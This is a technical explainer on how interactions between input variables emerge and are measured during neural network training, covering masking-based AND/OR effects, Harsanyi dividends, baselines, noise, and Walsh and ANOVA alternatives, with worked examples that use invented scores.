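# How interactions between input variables emerge during neural network training

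## What it means for input variables to interact inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a sentence, an image or a row of a table, and computes an output, such as a score for how favourable a film review is. Training changes the parameters in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples.

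A network's output rarely depends on each part of its input separately. Two parts interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the other. In a review, for example, the word "not" lowers the score when "good" follows it and raises the score when "bad" follows it, so its contribution cannot be fixed. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) use "not good" as the simplest example in their survey, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*. A network's parameters are usually random before training, so it does not respond sensibly to such phrases at first. Its useful interactions form during training, and researchers can measure them as they form.

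### "Not good" at three moments of training

Take a network that scores phrases, with positive numbers for favourable ones, and feed it "not good" with one or both words missing. Suppose (all the scores here are invented) that it gives 0 when it receives neither word, −0.5 for "not" alone, 2 for "good" alone and −1.5 for "not good". If each word simply added its own effect, the phrase would score 1.5. It scores −1.5, and the difference of −3 belongs to the pair:

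joint effect = score("not good") − score("not") − score("good") + score(nothing) = −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3

Each single-word score includes the network's output for an empty input. Subtracting two such scores removes that output twice, so the last term adds it back once. The pieces then add up exactly to the score of the phrase: 0 − 0.5 + 2 − 3 = −1.5.

A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment of training. One can repeat the calculation on three checkpoints of the same network to see how the joint effect changes.

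| Checkpoint | Nothing | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Late | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |

At the early checkpoint, "good" already raises a phrase's score, but the phrase's score is only the sum of its words' scores. By the middle checkpoint an interaction has emerged, although the network still gets the phrase wrong. The score of the whole phrase has only moved from 0.3 to 0.1, so someone who tracked that score alone would conclude that little had happened. Later training could also weaken the interaction or turn it positive.

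Some interactions help a network only on the examples it was trained on. The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers. Training loss is the loss on the examples used for training, and test loss is the loss on examples kept apart from them. A negative joint effect for "not good" should lower both. But if a certain actor's name and the word "Tuesday" happen to occur together in a handful of favourable training reviews, a positive joint effect for that pair would lower the training loss without improving predictions on new reviews. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of its performance on new ones. The usual sign is a widening gap between test loss and training loss.

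### Input variables, masking and order

Input variables are the parts of the input that one chooses to keep or remove, such as words, image patches or the columns of a table. Most networks require an input of a certain form, so one usually cannot just delete a variable. Masking instead replaces the variable's information with a fixed reference value, called the baseline value. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, mask a word by replacing its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside a language model) with a baseline embedding. In a three-dimensional scan of a motorbike, they mask a wheel by moving all its points to the centre of the scan.

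The output must also be a single number. For a classifier, Zhang, Ren and Lou use the log odds of the correct category, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of all other categories combined. The choice of scale matters because effects that add up in log odds do not generally add up in probabilities, so a network can have an interaction on one scale and none on the other.

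The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it. Single-variable effects have order 1, and "not good" has order 2. Zhang, Li and colleagues give an example of order 3 in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*. Image patches showing a dog's nose, tongue and cheek together form a snout, which pushes the output towards "dog", and masking any one of the three removes the effect. This is an AND interaction because it needs every variable in the set. They also use OR interactions, which need only one unmasked variable. For example, either of two spotted patches is enough to signal a speckled coat.

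For larger sets the calculation proceeds from the bottom up. The effect of a set is the score with only that set unmasked, minus the score for an empty input and minus the effects of all the smaller sets inside it. Here it is for "not very good", again with invented scores and 0 for an empty input:

| Words left unmasked | Score | Effect of exactly this set |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
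| "very" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not", "very" | −0.4 | 0 |
| "very", "good" | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| "not", "good" | −1.5 | −3 |
| "not", "very", "good" | −1 | −0.1 |

The three-word effect is close to zero even though all three words matter, because single words and pairs account for nearly all of the score.

Statisticians often use a looser definition, which is easily confused with the masking definition. In Tsang and colleagues' version, a set of variables interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one variable in the set. For example, sin(x₁ + x₂) contains an interaction even though it has no product term. Under this definition, an interaction among three variables implies an interaction within every pair of them, which is not always true under the masking definition. If a network's output rises by 1 when nose, tongue and cheek are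 all visible and otherwise stays the same, the trio has a masking effect of 1 and every pair has an effect of 0. A complex interaction can therefore appear during training without any simpler interactions among its variables.

### Why a short list would be informative

A set of *n* variables has 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one. Ten words give 1,024 subsets, twenty give about a million, and thirty give more than a billion. Since every subset can have its own effect, a complete list of these effects is usually no easier to understand than the network itself.

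Interactions are easier to study when most of their effects are negligible. An interaction is salient if its absolute effect exceeds a stated threshold, and a network's interactions are sparse if few of the possible ones are salient. With a threshold of 0.3, four of the seven effects for "not very good" are salient: those of "not", "good", "very good" and "not good". Those four alone reproduce the full phrase's score of −1 and come within 0.1 of the score for every masked version. They therefore describe nearly all of how the network scores the phrase, so a researcher could track four numbers through training instead of seven, and the reduction is far greater with ten variables.

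Real networks appear to behave this way, at least on the small sets of variables for which researchers can test every subset. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) computed the effects of all 2ⁿ subsets for given inputs and found most of them close to zero. Zhang, Ren and Lou examined image classifiers and language models with ten variables per input, which gives 2,048 possible AND and OR effects. They counted an effect as salient if its size exceeded 2% of the average change in output between a fully masked and a fully visible input, and the average number of salient effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. Some of this sparsity comes from the method, which searches among the possible AND-OR descriptions for one whose absolute effects have a small sum. But the 100 largest effects alone reproduced the outputs on the masked inputs with an R² of about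 0.997 (1 would be a perfect match), which the search could not have achieved if no accurate short description existed.

### Interaction, dependence and connection

In ordinary speech, "these two variables are related" can refer to at least three things: an interaction in the function the network computes, a statistical dependence in the data, or a link between neurons.

Two variables are dependent if knowing one gives information about the other. How often "not" and "good" occur together does not affect the calculation of their joint effect, which needs only the four scores. *The Difference Between Interaction and Association*, a guide from the statistics-training site The Analysis Factor, gives an example of interaction without dependence. Researchers randomly assign people to a training course or a control group, so the group is independent of the score on an earlier test. A successful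 course can still weaken the link between earlier and later scores, which means that group and earlier score interact. Variables can also be dependent without interacting. Teenage boys and girls differ in average height, but in the guide's example an extra centimetre goes with the same extra weight in both.

A common way of studying data is to compare how well each variable predicts an outcome alone with how well all of them predict it together, but this comparison can hide the difference between interaction and dependence. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example. Let the outcome be Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed, each with variance 1. In one version, c is 0 and the variables are independent, so there is neither interaction nor dependence. In the other, c is √6 and the variables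 have a correlation of 0.5, so there are both. In both versions, each variable alone explains half the variance of Y, and the two together explain all of it. The figures match because, in the second version, the interaction makes the variables explain more together than separately, the dependence makes them partly redundant, and the two effects cancel.

The interactions in a network are not entirely separate from the data. König and colleagues define a "pure" interaction as what remains of a function after subtracting its best additive approximation, and which approximation is best depends on the data distribution. The same function can therefore have different pure interactions on different data. The masking definition avoids this dependence, but it relies on the network's response to fragments such as a lone "not", which may never occur in the data. The data also affect training, since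 they determine which interactions are useful to learn.

Two inputs can feed the same neuron through very large weights without interacting, if the neuron only adds them up and everything after it is also additive. An interaction requires a nonlinear step. For example, if each input is either 0 or 1, and a neuron outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 in the other three cases, so the joint effect is 1. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) describes interactions as created by nonlinear hidden units, with later layers carrying their influence to the output. Strong weights into a shared unit therefore suggest where an interaction might arise, though later layers may still cancel it.

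Zhang, Ren and Lou hold that the whole network, rather than particular neurons, encodes an interaction, and they contrast their approach with research into the roles of individual neurons and circuits. Their claim is partly true by definition, because their measure uses only the network's inputs and outputs. An identifiable circuit could still produce a given interaction. Because the measure doesn't depend on a network's internal workings, researchers can use it to compare the interactions of two networks with entirely different architectures, or of one network before and after its internal workings have changed.

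### Where the idea came from

Tsang and colleagues trace the study of interactions back to John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert, whose agricultural trials at Rothamsted in England from 1843 used factorial designs, which test every combination of treatments. Many researchers still preferred to investigate one question at a time. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher insisted that only factorial designs could reveal interactions, and he developed the analysis of variance, which can detect them. The four scores for "not good" are the results of a small factorial experiment on a network.

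The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how much groups of players can obtain by working together. John Harsanyi introduced it in 1959. Besner (2022) explains in *The grand dividends value* that Harsanyi supposed each player belongs to every possible coalition at once, and each coalition pays its members a dividend on top of what they get from the others. A coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. For two players, the dividend is the worth of the pair minus the worth of each player alone, which is the same as the joint effect of the two words (an empty coalition is worth nothing, so the fourth term drops out). Dehez (2015) notes in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* that dividends can be negative, and that dividing each one equally among its coalition's members yields the Shapley value, the best-known rule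 for sharing out the gains of a game. Every game has exactly one set of dividends, so a network's outputs on all the masked inputs completely determine its AND effects, as long as no OR effects are allowed.

Other game theorists wanted to measure how players interact in general, not just when everyone else is absent. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, credit the first such index to Guillermo Owen. Owen's index averages the joint effect of two players over all the groups they might join. In "not very good", the joint effect of "not" and "good" is −3 with "very" masked and −3.1 with "very" present, so the index gives −3.05. Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda rediscovered the index some twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch extended it to interactions among more than two players. Roubens and Grabisch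 (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, worked out axioms for indices of this kind. At first, these indices were used mainly for decisions that weigh several criteria. *Faith-Shap* (2022) later compared several of them by the axioms they satisfy, for use with machine-learning models.

One early approach, used by Muriel Gevrey and colleagues in 2006, measured interactions in small neural networks with mixed partial derivatives, which show how the effect of one input changes as another varies. This method does not work for the many modern networks built from piecewise-linear units, because their mixed partial derivatives are zero almost everywhere. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) instead uses Harsanyi's game-theoretic approach, with the network as the game and the input variables as the players. A player is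 absent when its variable is masked with a baseline value.

### What there is to explain

In this view, a trained network is a single game with one set of dividends, and training produces a series of games with the same players, one for each checkpoint, as the dividends change. Most studies that track the dividends directly come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Research on gradient descent (the standard training procedure) and on the statistics of data examines the same changes in other ways.

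The basic descriptive question is which interactions appear at each stage of training and which of them last. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that simple interactions come to dominate first and more complex ones grow later, on tasks using tabular, image and text data. If that is right, the order needs an explanation, since nothing in the definition of an interaction favours small sets of variables over large ones. We also need to explain why so few interactions are strong at the end of training, when ten input variables form over a thousand subsets, each of which could have an effect.

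## Measuring interactions at a training checkpoint by masking inputs

To track interactions through training, researchers have to measure them the same way at every checkpoint. They usually run the network at that checkpoint on every masked version of one input, then convert the outputs into AND and OR effects. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure throughout the training of classifiers for images, sentences and three-dimensional scans.

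### From one input to 1,024 outputs

The first step is to choose about ten input variables. Ren and colleagues draw ten words at random from a sentence, excluding punctuation and common words such as "the". For an image, they divide it into an 8 × 8 grid and draw ten patches from the central 6 × 6 region. For a scan, they group the points into 30 clusters and draw ten. The rest of the input stays visible as a fixed background.

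The output is usually the log odds of the correct category. A probability of 0.5 gives log odds of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6.

Ten variables give 1,024 versions of the input. Masking a word replaces it with the special token that BERT, the language model in these experiments, uses for hidden words. Masking a cluster of points moves them all to the cluster's centre. For images, Ren and colleagues mask a patch inside the network by setting the corresponding block of an early feature map (a grid of intermediate values) to zero. The network runs once on each version, and the remaining steps are arithmetic on the 1,024 outputs.

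### AND effects and their mirror image

Write v(T) for the output when only the chosen variables in the set T are visible, N for the set of all chosen variables, and |S| for the number of variables in S. The AND effect of S is an alternating sum over all its subsets T:

AND(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

The sum adds the output for S, subtracts the outputs for subsets with one variable fewer, adds those for subsets with two fewer, and so on. For "not very good", the invented scores used earlier give −1 + 0.4 − 2.6 + 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 + 2 − 0 = −0.1, which matches the bottom-up calculation.

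The OR effect starts from the full input and masks variables instead of revealing them. With N∖T for all the chosen variables except those in T, it is

OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N∖T)

This is the AND formula with "visible" and "masked" exchanged and the sign reversed. A network with two variables, a and b, illustrates why both are useful. Its output is 1 when at least one variable is visible and 0 otherwise.

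| Set | AND effect | OR effect |
|---|---|---|
| a | v(a) − v(∅) = 1 | v(ab) − v(b) = 0 |
| b | v(b) − v(∅) = 1 | v(ab) − v(a) = 0 |
| a and b | v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅) = −1 | −v(ab) + v(a) + v(b) − v(∅) = 1 |

The function can be written with one OR effect or with three AND effects, one of which is a −1 that only corrects for counting the output of 1 twice. A function that outputs 1 only when both variables are present needs one AND effect or three OR effects.

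### Dividing the output between AND and OR

Real networks may contain relationships of both kinds, so the method divides each output into a part a(T), which the AND effects describe, and a part o(T), which the OR effects describe:

a(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T)
o(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T)

The two parts add up to v(T) for any value of γ(T), so there is one free number for each masked input. Ren and colleagues choose these numbers to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR effects. They call this objective LASSO-like, after a regression method that penalizes the absolute size of coefficients, which tends to make many of them exactly zero. In the example above, the sum is 3 for the all-AND description, 2 for an even split and 1 for the all-OR description, so minimizing it gives the single OR effect.

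In the newest version of the procedure, Zhang and colleagues search over the effects directly. They minimize the same sum but require the effects to match each output only to within 2% of the average change in output between a fully masked and a fully visible input. Ren and colleagues allow a similar correction to each output.

The shortest description is not always unique. Suppose "good" raises a score by 1 unless "not" is also visible, and "not" alone does nothing. One description gives "good" an effect of 1 and the pair an AND effect of −1. Another gives "not" an effect of −1 and the pair an OR effect of 1. Both reproduce every score with effects whose absolute values sum to 2, as does any weighted average of them. The choice of description therefore determines whether "not" has a negative effect of its own.

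Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, tested how much this matters in practice. They ran the extraction twice on the same BERT model and sentence, with different random starting values for γ, and compared the 100 strongest effects of each kind. The two runs shared 11% of their AND interactions and 16% of their OR interactions in the smaller of two BERT models, and 18% and 21% in the larger. Ten variables form 1,024 possible sets, and two random selections of 100 would share about 10% on average. This test is strict because many of the 100 effects may be too small for their ranking to mean much. But even the five strongest effects differed between runs on one example sentence from the paper.

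They attribute the disagreement to different local minima with similar values of the objective, but the objective is convex, so all its local minima have the same value. Runs that disagree have therefore either reached different minima with the same value or stopped before reaching a minimum, and more careful optimization would fix only the second case.

### Why the effects always add up

Whatever split the search chooses, the effects reproduce the network's output on every masked input exactly, provided the method allows no tolerance. For every set T of visible variables,

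v(T) = v(∅) + (AND effects of all non-empty sets inside T) + (OR effects of all sets that share a variable with T)

This is the universal matching property. The proof for the AND part is short. Add up the AND effects of all subsets of T, counting the output for the fully masked input as the effect of the empty set. For any L inside T, the output for L enters this sum once for every set S that contains L and lies within T. If T has d more variables than L, there are C(d, m) such sets with m extra variables, and each contributes with the sign (−1)^m. The total coefficient is therefore

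Σ (−1)^m · C(d, m) = (1 − 1)^d

which is 0 unless d = 0. Everything cancels except the output for T itself.

The same cancellation proves the OR part, with visible and masked variables exchanged. The OR effects of all non-empty sets add up to o(N) − o(∅), and those of the sets containing only masked variables add up to o(N) − o(T). The effects of the remaining sets, which share a variable with T, therefore add up to the difference, o(T) − o(∅). The method assigns the entire output for the fully masked input to the AND part, so o(∅) is zero and this sum equals o(T).

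This proof doesn't depend on the outputs coming from a neural network, so the effects would match 1,024 random numbers just as perfectly. With AND effects alone, the calculation rewrites 1,024 numbers as 1,024 other numbers. Adding OR effects gives about twice as many effects as outputs, so there is more than one way to divide the outputs between AND and OR effects.

Ren and colleagues list universal matching among four properties that they say guarantee a faithful explanation. But it also holds for an untrained network, and for a function that produces the same outputs as the network by a completely different mechanism. Exact matching is therefore no evidence about the network's mechanism, and Chen and colleagues do not regard it as a final guarantee of faithfulness. A close match using only a few effects is more informative, because a few effects could not closely match random outputs.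 Proofs that few effects are salient therefore need conditions on the network, while universal matching needs none. Even then, the match covers only masked versions of one input. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" that the network computes.

### Which effects are salient

The number of effects needed to describe a network depends partly on the threshold for salience. Ren and colleagues set it at 3% of the average change in output between fully masked and fully visible inputs, slightly above the 2% that Zhang and colleagues use. Chen and colleagues use 5% of the largest effect for the same input. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescale the absolute effects for each input so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, and keep those above 0.1.

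These rules can disagree. The seven AND effects for "not very good" were −0.5, 0.1, 2, 0, 0.5, −3 and −0.1, and the whole phrase changes the output by 1. If this were the only input, a threshold of 3% of that change would be 0.03, and six effects would be salient. The threshold would be 0.15 under Chen and colleagues' rule and 0.3 under Qin and colleagues', and four effects would be salient under either. The largest effect is three times the total change in output because positive and negative effects partly cancel. Counts of salient interactions from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

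### Extracting interactions shared by several models

Chen and colleagues address the ambiguity by extracting interactions from several models at once. They reason that an interaction found in models trained separately for the same task is less likely to be a peculiarity of one model. For each set of variables, their objective takes the largest absolute effect in any of the models, then adds these maxima over all sets. If two models each have one effect of size 1, the total is 1 if the effects belong to the same set and 2 if they belong to different sets. The search favours lower totals, and therefore descriptions on which the models agree.

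With this objective alone, a model could acquire redundant effects without penalty, as long as each stayed below the largest effect for its set. Chen and colleagues therefore add the ordinary sum of absolute effects, with a smaller weight. They also use a common γ for each masked input across the models, plus a limited correction for each model.

In an example comparing the 50 strongest interactions from each of two BERT models, joint extraction found 25 shared interactions, while separate extraction found 16. Joint extraction also increased the overlap between two image classifiers with different architectures, and in every comparison simple interactions were more often shared than complex ones. It made the descriptions slightly less sparse. Some of the extra agreement arises because the objective rewards it, so the higher overlap alone does not prove that the shared interactions are closer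 to what the models compute. The result does show that, among the many descriptions that fit each model, some agree more across models than others.

Chen and colleagues count an interaction as shared only if it is salient in every model, while Zhang and colleagues also require it to have the same sign across models.

### Cost, and what ten variables leave out

Each added variable doubles the number of runs, from 1,024 for ten variables to about a billion for thirty. Ren and colleagues report 35 to 40 seconds per input, so their 50 test inputs take about half an hour at each checkpoint. If the time grew in proportion to the number of masked inputs, one input with thirty variables would take more than a year. Zhang and colleagues found the computation intractable even for a 5 × 5 image grid when an analysis needed all 25 blocks, so they merged neighbouring blocks to leave 13 variables.

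Researchers therefore usually measure only part of an input, and the background variables they leave visible affect the result. In "not very good", for example, the joint effect of "not" and "good" was −3.1 instead of −3 when "very" stayed visible, because the measurement then included the −0.1 that belonged to all three words. In general, the AND effect measured for a set S equals the effect of S itself plus the effects of every larger set made by adding visible background variables to S.

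The order of a measured interaction therefore depends on which variables are chosen. When ten of an image's 64 patches are variables, the measured effect of a single patch also includes every AND interaction between that patch and the 54 background patches, so a low measured order does not show that the network uses only a few parts of the image. The order also depends on how large each variable is. If the phrase "not good" is one variable, as it could be in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with language models, the interaction between "not" and "good" becomes part of that variable's individual effect.

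Qin and colleagues found that the results can be very sensitive to the background. They gave language models multiple-choice questions, treating the words of the question and options as variables and the surrounding template as background. They made trivial changes to the template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of its salient interactions changed sign, more than doubled or shrank to less than half. In one example, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Some of this instability could come from the extraction method rather than the models, because Qin and colleagues use the kind of AND-OR search that Chen and colleagues found to depend on its starting values.

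### The effect of the baseline value

A baseline value is supposed to stand for missing information, but few inputs have a value that plainly does so. The choice of baseline can change which interactions the method finds. This can happen, for example, with a function that multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1, when each is masked with the same baseline value.

| Baseline value | Output when fully masked | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Joint effect |
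|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The function and the input are the same in every row, and each row adds up to the correct output of 1. With a baseline of 0, the output comes entirely from the interaction. The other baselines also produce single-variable effects, and the joint effect ranges from 0.25 to 4 across the rows.

Ren and colleagues show that, for any function with a Taylor series (an expansion into powers of the inputs) around the baseline, the AND effect of a set of variables is the sum of the terms that contain all of those variables and no others. Moving the baseline changes the expansion and therefore the effects.

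They use a single baseline for each type of data and do not compare alternatives, so their experiments do not show how much the measured mix of simple and complex interactions depends on this choice. They do cite their group's earlier work on learning better baseline values. Masking inside an image classifier adds another complication because each value in a feature map depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, so a block's edges carry information from just outside the corresponding patch.

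### Noise grows with order

Small irregularities in the outputs can produce large errors in complex interactions. Suppose each masked output contains an independent random error with variance s². The AND effect of k variables adds or subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. Signs do not affect variances, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the effect has variance 2ᵏs². The same holds for OR effects. If the standard deviation of each error is 0.05, that of a pairwise effect is 0.1, but that of a ten-variable effect is 1.6. (Walsh coefficients, another measure of interaction, average over all the masked inputs and avoid this growth.)

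It is a strong assumption that the noise is independent across masked inputs. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so the "noise" is better thought of as small irregularities from one masked input to another. Similar masked inputs may have similar errors, which partly cancel in the alternating sum.

Noise also affects the totals for each order, because some orders contain many more sets than others. Ten variables form 10 sets of order 1, 210 of order 6 and only one of order 10. If the outputs were only independent noise, the total absolute AND effect would peak at order 6, at about 120 times the total for order 1. High totals at middle orders can therefore appear even when the network has learned nothing.

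The small tolerance in the extraction is meant to absorb such noise, but it lets complex interactions change more than simple ones. In a description with only AND effects, shifting each of the four outputs behind a pairwise effect by 2% of the total change in output can move that effect by at most 8% of the total change. For a ten-variable effect, the limit is more than 20 times the total change, though such shifts would also alter other effects. The search could therefore remove some real complex interactions along with the noise.

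### Making checkpoints comparable

A comparison between checkpoints should change only the network's parameters and keep the inputs, the variables in each input, the background and the baseline values the same. Zhang and colleagues use the same 200 images at every checkpoint. They choose the ten image blocks with the largest average activation. This rule could select different blocks as activations change during training, so the blocks have to be chosen once and reused at every checkpoint.

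The output must also refer to the same answer at every checkpoint. For a classifier, this can be the correct category. A language model's most probable next word may change during training, and switching to the log odds of the new word would change the quantity being measured. The γ search should start from the same values at every checkpoint, and repeating it from several starts would show how much of an apparent change comes from the extraction. Chen and colleagues' joint extraction could be used across checkpoints to reduce spurious differences, but because it favours agreement, it could also hide real differences.

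Even if the baseline is the same number or token at every checkpoint, what it represents in the network may change. The layers before a masked feature map continue to train, so a zero in the map may represent something different later on. Similarly, training can alter the embedding BERT uses for a hidden word.

The scale of the outputs usually changes as well. If the average change in output grows from 2 to 5, a 3% threshold rises from 0.06 to 0.15, and an effect that stays at 0.1 no longer counts as salient. Ren and colleagues also divide the total strength at each order by the average total across orders, to correct for the general growth in outputs. This can make simple interactions appear to weaken when only complex ones have changed. Suppose there were only two orders, and the total for simple interactions stayed at 4 between two checkpoints while the total for complex ones rose from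 1 to 4. The normalized strength would fall from 1.6 to 1 for simple interactions and rise from 0.4 to 1 for complex ones.

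## Other measures of interaction and how they can disagree

AND and OR effects are one way to break down a network's responses to masked inputs. Theoretical work on learning often uses Walsh coefficients instead, and statisticians use the analysis of variance. All of these can reproduce the same outputs exactly, but the same network can appear to rely on few or many interactions, and on simple or complex ones, depending on which method is used.

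### Walsh coefficients

The parity of a set of variables is 1 when an even number of them are visible and −1 when an odd number are. Any function of the masked inputs is a weighted sum of parities. The weights are its Walsh coefficients, also known as Fourier coefficients, and the size of the set is the coefficient's degree. With n variables, the coefficient of a set S is

W(S) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) · v(T)

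where the sum runs over every set T of visible variables, and |S∩T| is the number of variables in S that are visible. Each coefficient therefore depends on all 2ⁿ outputs, while the AND effect of S depends only on outputs with everything outside S masked.

For "not good", with scores of 0, −0.5, 2 and −1.5, the coefficient of the pair is (0 + 0.5 − 2 − 1.5)/4 = −0.75, a quarter of the AND effect. The coefficients of "not" and "good" are 1 and −0.25. Their signs are the opposite of the words' average effects because a parity drops from 1 to −1 when one of its variables becomes visible. Multiplying a single-word coefficient by −2 gives the average effect of adding that word, which is −2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good". The AND effects were −0.5 and 2, so "good" is four times as strong as "not" when measured by AND effects but a quarter as strong when measured by Walsh coefficients. The measures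 disagree because the AND effect of "good" is its effect when it appears alone, while its Walsh coefficient also includes its effect when "not" is present, where it lowers the score by 1.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive the conversion in both directions:

W(S) = (−1)^|S| · Σ AND(K)/2^|K|
AND(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ W(K)

Both sums run over all sets K that contain S, including S itself. The AND effect of the empty set is the model's output when every input is masked. In "not very good", the AND effect is −3 for the pair "not" and "good" and −0.1 for all three words together, so the pair's Walsh coefficient is −3/4 − 0.1/8 = −0.7625.

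### Functional ANOVA

The functional analysis of variance (ANOVA) requires a probability distribution over inputs as well as a function. Its first component is the overall average output. A single variable's component is the average output given that variable's value, minus the overall average. A larger set's component is the average output given the values of its variables, minus the components of all its smaller subsets, including the overall average. If the variables are independent, the variances of the components add up to the variance of the output, so each set has a definite share of it.

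When each variable is visible with probability ½, independently of the others, the component of S is W(S) times the parity of S, and its variance is W(S)². The pair then accounts for about 35% of the variance in the scores for "not good". Grabisch and Labreuche instead let each variable range evenly from 0 to 1 and interpolate the outputs between the extremes. This divides the variance of each component by 3^|S| (243 for five variables) and reduces the pair's share to 15%. The same function can therefore look simpler or more complex under ANOVA, depending on the input distribution.

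### An AND and a parity, described both ways

The disagreement is clearest for two functions of three variables. The first outputs 1 when all three variables are visible and 0 otherwise, as in the example of the dog's snout made up of nose, tongue and cheek. The second is the parity of the three variables.

| Size of set | Number of sets | Snout: AND effect of each | Snout: Walsh coefficient of each | Parity: AND effect of each | Parity: Walsh coefficient of each |
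|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −1/8 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1/8 | −8 | 1 |

An AND of k variables has one AND effect of 1 but 2ᵏ Walsh coefficients of size 1/2ᵏ, so with ten variables it has 1,024 Walsh coefficients of about 0.001 each. A parity of k variables has one Walsh coefficient of 1 but an AND effect of size 2^|S| for every subset S of the variables. With ten variables, that makes 1,024 AND effects, the largest of size 1,024, even though the parity's output is always 1 or −1.

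A function can be sparse (have few non-zero coefficients) when written as a weighted sum of ANDs but dense when written as a weighted sum of parities, or the reverse. Complexity theorists count the coefficients in each form separately. *One-way communication complexity and non-adaptive decision trees* (2021) relates the number of non-zero AND coefficients to the number of questions of the form "are all these variables 1?" needed to determine a function's value. The number of non-zero Walsh (parity) coefficients is similarly related to the number of parity questions needed.

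Whether a function counts as low-order also depends on the basis. The snout has only an order-3 AND effect, but in the Walsh description orders 1 and 2 each account for 43% of its variance and order 3 for 14%. The two descriptions agree on the highest order present, because converting a set's coefficient from one to the other uses only the coefficients of that set and of larger sets that contain it. If no AND effect involves more than d variables, no Walsh coefficient does either, and one description can have at most 2^d times as many non-zero terms as the other (4 times for d = 2 and 1,024 times for d = 10).

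### What "simple first" means in each basis

Suppose a network learns the snout as a whole, so that its output for the three patches together rises steadily from 0 to 1. Only one of its AND effects grows, the complex interaction among all three patches. Its Walsh coefficients grow at every order at the same time, and orders 1 and 2 account for most of the variance.

Now suppose that the network acquires the snout's Walsh coefficients in order of degree, and each stays fixed once it appears. The AND effects would change as follows:

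| Walsh coefficients learned so far | AND effect of each patch | AND effect of each pair | AND effect of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to degree 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to degree 2 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Up to degree 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher tracking AND effects would see single-patch effects appear, reverse and vanish, and pairwise effects appear and vanish. A researcher tracking Walsh coefficients would also find simple interactions first, but would see no coefficient reverse or vanish. A least-squares fit limited to pairs would also produce the middle row when applied to the finished snout, so a method that ignores larger sets can report pairwise AND effects that do not exist.

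Anyone who claims that networks learn simple interactions first therefore needs to state which basis they are using. The AND-OR extraction used in the tracking studies and the parities used in theories of gradient descent can each support such a claim, but the two claims are different.

### Weights and derivatives

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* introduced Neural Interaction Detection, which infers interactions from a network's weights without masking. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, the method takes the smallest absolute weight from the variables in a set, because the variables can interact at a neuron only if all of them reach that neuron. It then multiplies this weight by an estimate of the neuron's influence on the output, based on the absolute weights in later layers, and combines the results across neurons. The method avoids an exponential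 search and doesn't require running the network.

However, absolute weights cannot show when interactions in different neurons cancel. If one neuron outputs x₁ + x₂ when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for −x₁ − x₂, subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ + x₂, which contains no interaction. The method still assigns the pair a strength of 2. During training, this score could rise simply because the weights grow. It also describes the whole network, so it cannot show that an interaction matters for one input but not for another.

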